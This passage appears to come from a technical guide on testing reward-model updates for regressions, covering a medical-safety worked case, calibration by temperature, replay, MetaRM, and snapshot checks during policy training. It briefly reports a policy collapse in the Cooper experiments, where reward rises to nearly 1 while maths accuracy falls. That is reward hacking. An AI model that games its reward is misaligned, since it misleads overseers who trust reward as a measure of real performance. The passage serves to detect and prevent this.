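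| Slices | Pairs | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other three | 2,500 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 59% → 61% |
| Other three | 2,500 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 75% → 76% |
| Other three | 2,500 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 89% → 89% |
| Medical safety | 500 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 62% → 62% |
| Medical safety | 500 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 76% → 76% |
| Medical safety | 1,500 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 94% → 89.3% |

On the other three slices, ECE rises from 0.007 to (0.08 + 0.14 + 0.10)/3 = 0.107. On the medical slice, it rises from 0.030 to 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.097 = 0.100, and both results fail.

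The team fits a temperature on development pairs and gets about 2, which means that the margins have roughly doubled. After the team divides the margins by 2, ECE is 0.010 on both the medical slice and the other slices. The medical slice now looks better calibrated than before the update, but the division has restored none of the lost judgments. A team that checked only calibration at this point would have accepted the model.

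Next, the team has to find out whether the medical losses are real. A copy of the old model trained with another seed loses 44 medical pairs and gains 41, so randomness alone doesn't explain why the new model loses 110 and gains 40. No medical guideline has changed. New annotators, who can't see the old labels, judge all 150 changed pairs. They confirm the old label on 92 of the lost pairs and reverse it on 18, and they confirm it on 31 of the gained pairs and reverse it on 9. By their judgment, the old model was right on 92 + 9 = 101 pairs and the new one on 18 + 31 = 49. The net change is −52 pairs, or −2.1 points, with a lower limit of −3.2, so the medical slice still fails.

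In 78 of the 92 confirmed losses, the updated model gave a higher score to a shorter answer that left out a warning. The new training batch included 6,000 pairs from an editing project in which annotators preferred concise text. To test whether these pairs caused the losses, the team retrains without them, and the loss on the development medical pairs shrinks to 0.2 points.

The team rejects the update, and the policy stays on the old reward model. For the second attempt, the team keeps the editing pairs but mixes in 3,000 medical pairs from earlier training data. It uses a fresh reserve for the whole test because people have now read the first one. The new version passes on the medical slice, losing 38 of 2,500 pairs and gaining 35, a change of −0.1 points with a lower limit of −0.9. Against the reference version from a year earlier, it loses 70 and gains 55, a change of −0.6 points with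 a lower limit of −1.6, which is within the 2 points the team had allowed for the total loss. The other slices pass as well. Each attempt had at most a 1% chance of approving, by luck, a medical loss beyond the 1-point tolerance, so the chance across both attempts is at most 2%.

The margins are still about twice as wide as before, so the team divides them by a newly fitted temperature before the scores reach the policy. The team then tests the reward model in a best-of-n comparison and a short trial run.

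### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Same rankings, different scale | Divide the margins by a fitted temperature, or adjust the penalty weight |
| Confirmed lost orderings | Add old pairs to the training data, or retrain on everything |
| Old labels that contradict a revised guideline | Relabel the pairs and score them against the new labels |
| Real loss with no known cause | Restore the old version and investigate |

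Several of these can apply to one update, as in the worked case. Developers should correct the orderings first and fit the temperature last, because retraining changes the scale again.

Restoring the old version is risky if the policy has changed since, because the old reward model may misjudge the new policy's responses. However, its faults are known, unlike those of a model with an unexplained loss. Restoring it requires the old parameters, the scoring code and the fitted temperature. *The Frontier Must Grow* records the parent of every release and can switch back to it with one command.

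### How much replay is enough

Published results don't support a fixed percentage. In Shihab and colleagues' tests, 5% protected accuracy, but most of the loss of coverage remained. Wolf and colleagues found that including every prompt exactly once in their fixed-size sample helped only slightly, which suggests that the amount of data matters more than the range of prompts.

A small random share also contains very few rare judgments, so replay needs quotas by slice, just as the legacy set does.

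Replaying plenty of old experience can preserve a learned reward well during later training. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) trained agents on a sequence of tasks with this kind of replay. In three runs, the gap between the predicted reward for success and for non-success on an early task ended at 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its original size, although the researchers had predicted forgetting. The agents' policies did forget the task, and without replay, new training completely overwrote the internal representations.

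Research on language models suggests a better way to use old data, which is to penalise changes in the model's predictions on it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forgetting in Language Models* while training models on new text. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting and worked at least as well as ordinary training on the old text. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter model a hardware design language and replayed text that only resembled its original data, ordinary training on that text made forgetting worse, while the penalty almost removed it. In one of their tests, LoRA adapters without replay learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, which is a reason not to rely on an adapter alone. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replaying stand-in data cut forgetting about threefold, and that adding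 a light penalty on changed predictions cut it more than sevenfold with no loss of new learning.

For a reward model, the equivalent would be to penalise changes in the preference probability on old pairs:

$$p_{\text{old}}\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}} + (1-p_{\text{old}})\ln\frac{1-p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}$$

Ordinary replay rewards wider margins on old pairs, but this penalty discourages them. It rises from 0 to 0.10 if a margin doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. The penalty should therefore protect calibration as well as rankings, though none of these studies tested it on reward models. It would also preserve old mistakes, so superseded pairs have to be excluded from it.

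Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter network on 17,000 tokens per parameter, after which it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. When trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same network could improve its Spanish without losing English. If the comparison with a jointly trained model suggests that capacity is limited, using a larger network is better than adding more replay.

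A team can train versions with, say, 2%, 10% and 30% replay and compare them on the development pairs. It can then run the sealed test on the version that uses the least replay while meeting every tolerance.

### MetaRM

Developers sometimes have new responses but no labels for them. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents MetaRM for this case. The method adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses using only the labels from the original preference pairs.

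Each training step begins with several responses from the current policy to the same prompt. The measure J is larger when the reward model gives them more widely separated scores. MetaRM takes a temporary step that increases J, computes the ordinary preference loss L on original pairs at that temporary position, and applies the resulting gradient to the parameters it started from:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta')$$

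Here η and α are step sizes. For a small η, $L(\theta')$ is approximately $L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla J$. The added term is lowest when a step that improves the original pairs also spreads out the scores of the new responses, so training favours parameters where this happens.

Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on dialogue and summaries. Accuracy on held-out original pairs was about the same as with ordinary training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the one before reinforcement learning, excluding ties.

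| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | – | – | 72% |

The gains reversed in round 4 for dialogue and round 5 for summaries. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a drop of 5 or 6 points could be chance, but human judges recorded a decline in the same rounds on all three datasets. The decline may be because J rewards any gap between scores, even when the worse response scores higher, and the original labels can't correct mistakes on responses unlike the ones they cover. The comparisons with other training methods used MetaRM's best round, which overstates its performance if the same prompts were used to pick that round.

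Steady accuracy on the original pairs suggests that MetaRM causes little forgetting on average. It provides little evidence about how well the model scores the new responses, so each round still needs fresh labels on a sample of them and a comparison of the resulting policies.

### Reward models that change during policy training

Some methods update the reward model at every step of policy training, which leaves no time for a full acceptance test between updates. Developers can save a snapshot at fixed intervals and test that. Suppose a run scores 8,192 responses per step, 16 for each of 512 prompts. Testing a snapshot on 10,000 legacy pairs requires 20,000 scores, about as many as two and a half training steps. A test every 20 steps then adds about 12% to the scoring compute, but much less to the compute for the whole run, because generating responses takes far more compute than scoring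 them.

The interval between tests limits how long damage can go unnoticed. In the *Cooper* experiments, the policy that trained on a frozen reward model collapsed around step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 58% to below 52% while its reward climbed to nearly 1. The jointly updated reward model kept giving rewards of around 0.5. A test every 100 steps could have missed most of the decline in accuracy.

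That case also shows the limits of comparing the live reward model with a frozen copy, because the two must have disagreed more and more, and the frozen one was wrong. Rising disagreement is a reason to check an independent measure before deciding whether to restore the frozen copy. That measure could be exact answer checks or, for subjects without exact answers, human labels on a sample. *Cooper* had such a measure in its maths verifier, and a policy trained on the verifier's output alone averaged 57.5%, against 58.0% for *Cooper*.

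Each snapshot should be compared with both the version from the start of the run and the last snapshot that passed, because small losses can accumulate over hundreds of updates. The interim tests should use development pairs, since testing on a sealed set ten times in one run would make it unreliable as an independent check. The alarm threshold should also be corrected for repeated testing, because ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm in 40% of healthy runs.

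When a snapshot fails, developers also have to roll back the policy that trained on its scores. They therefore save the policy, the reward model and both optimiser states together, and return to the last set that passed. If the run finishes, they run the full sealed test on the final reward model before another policy trains on it.
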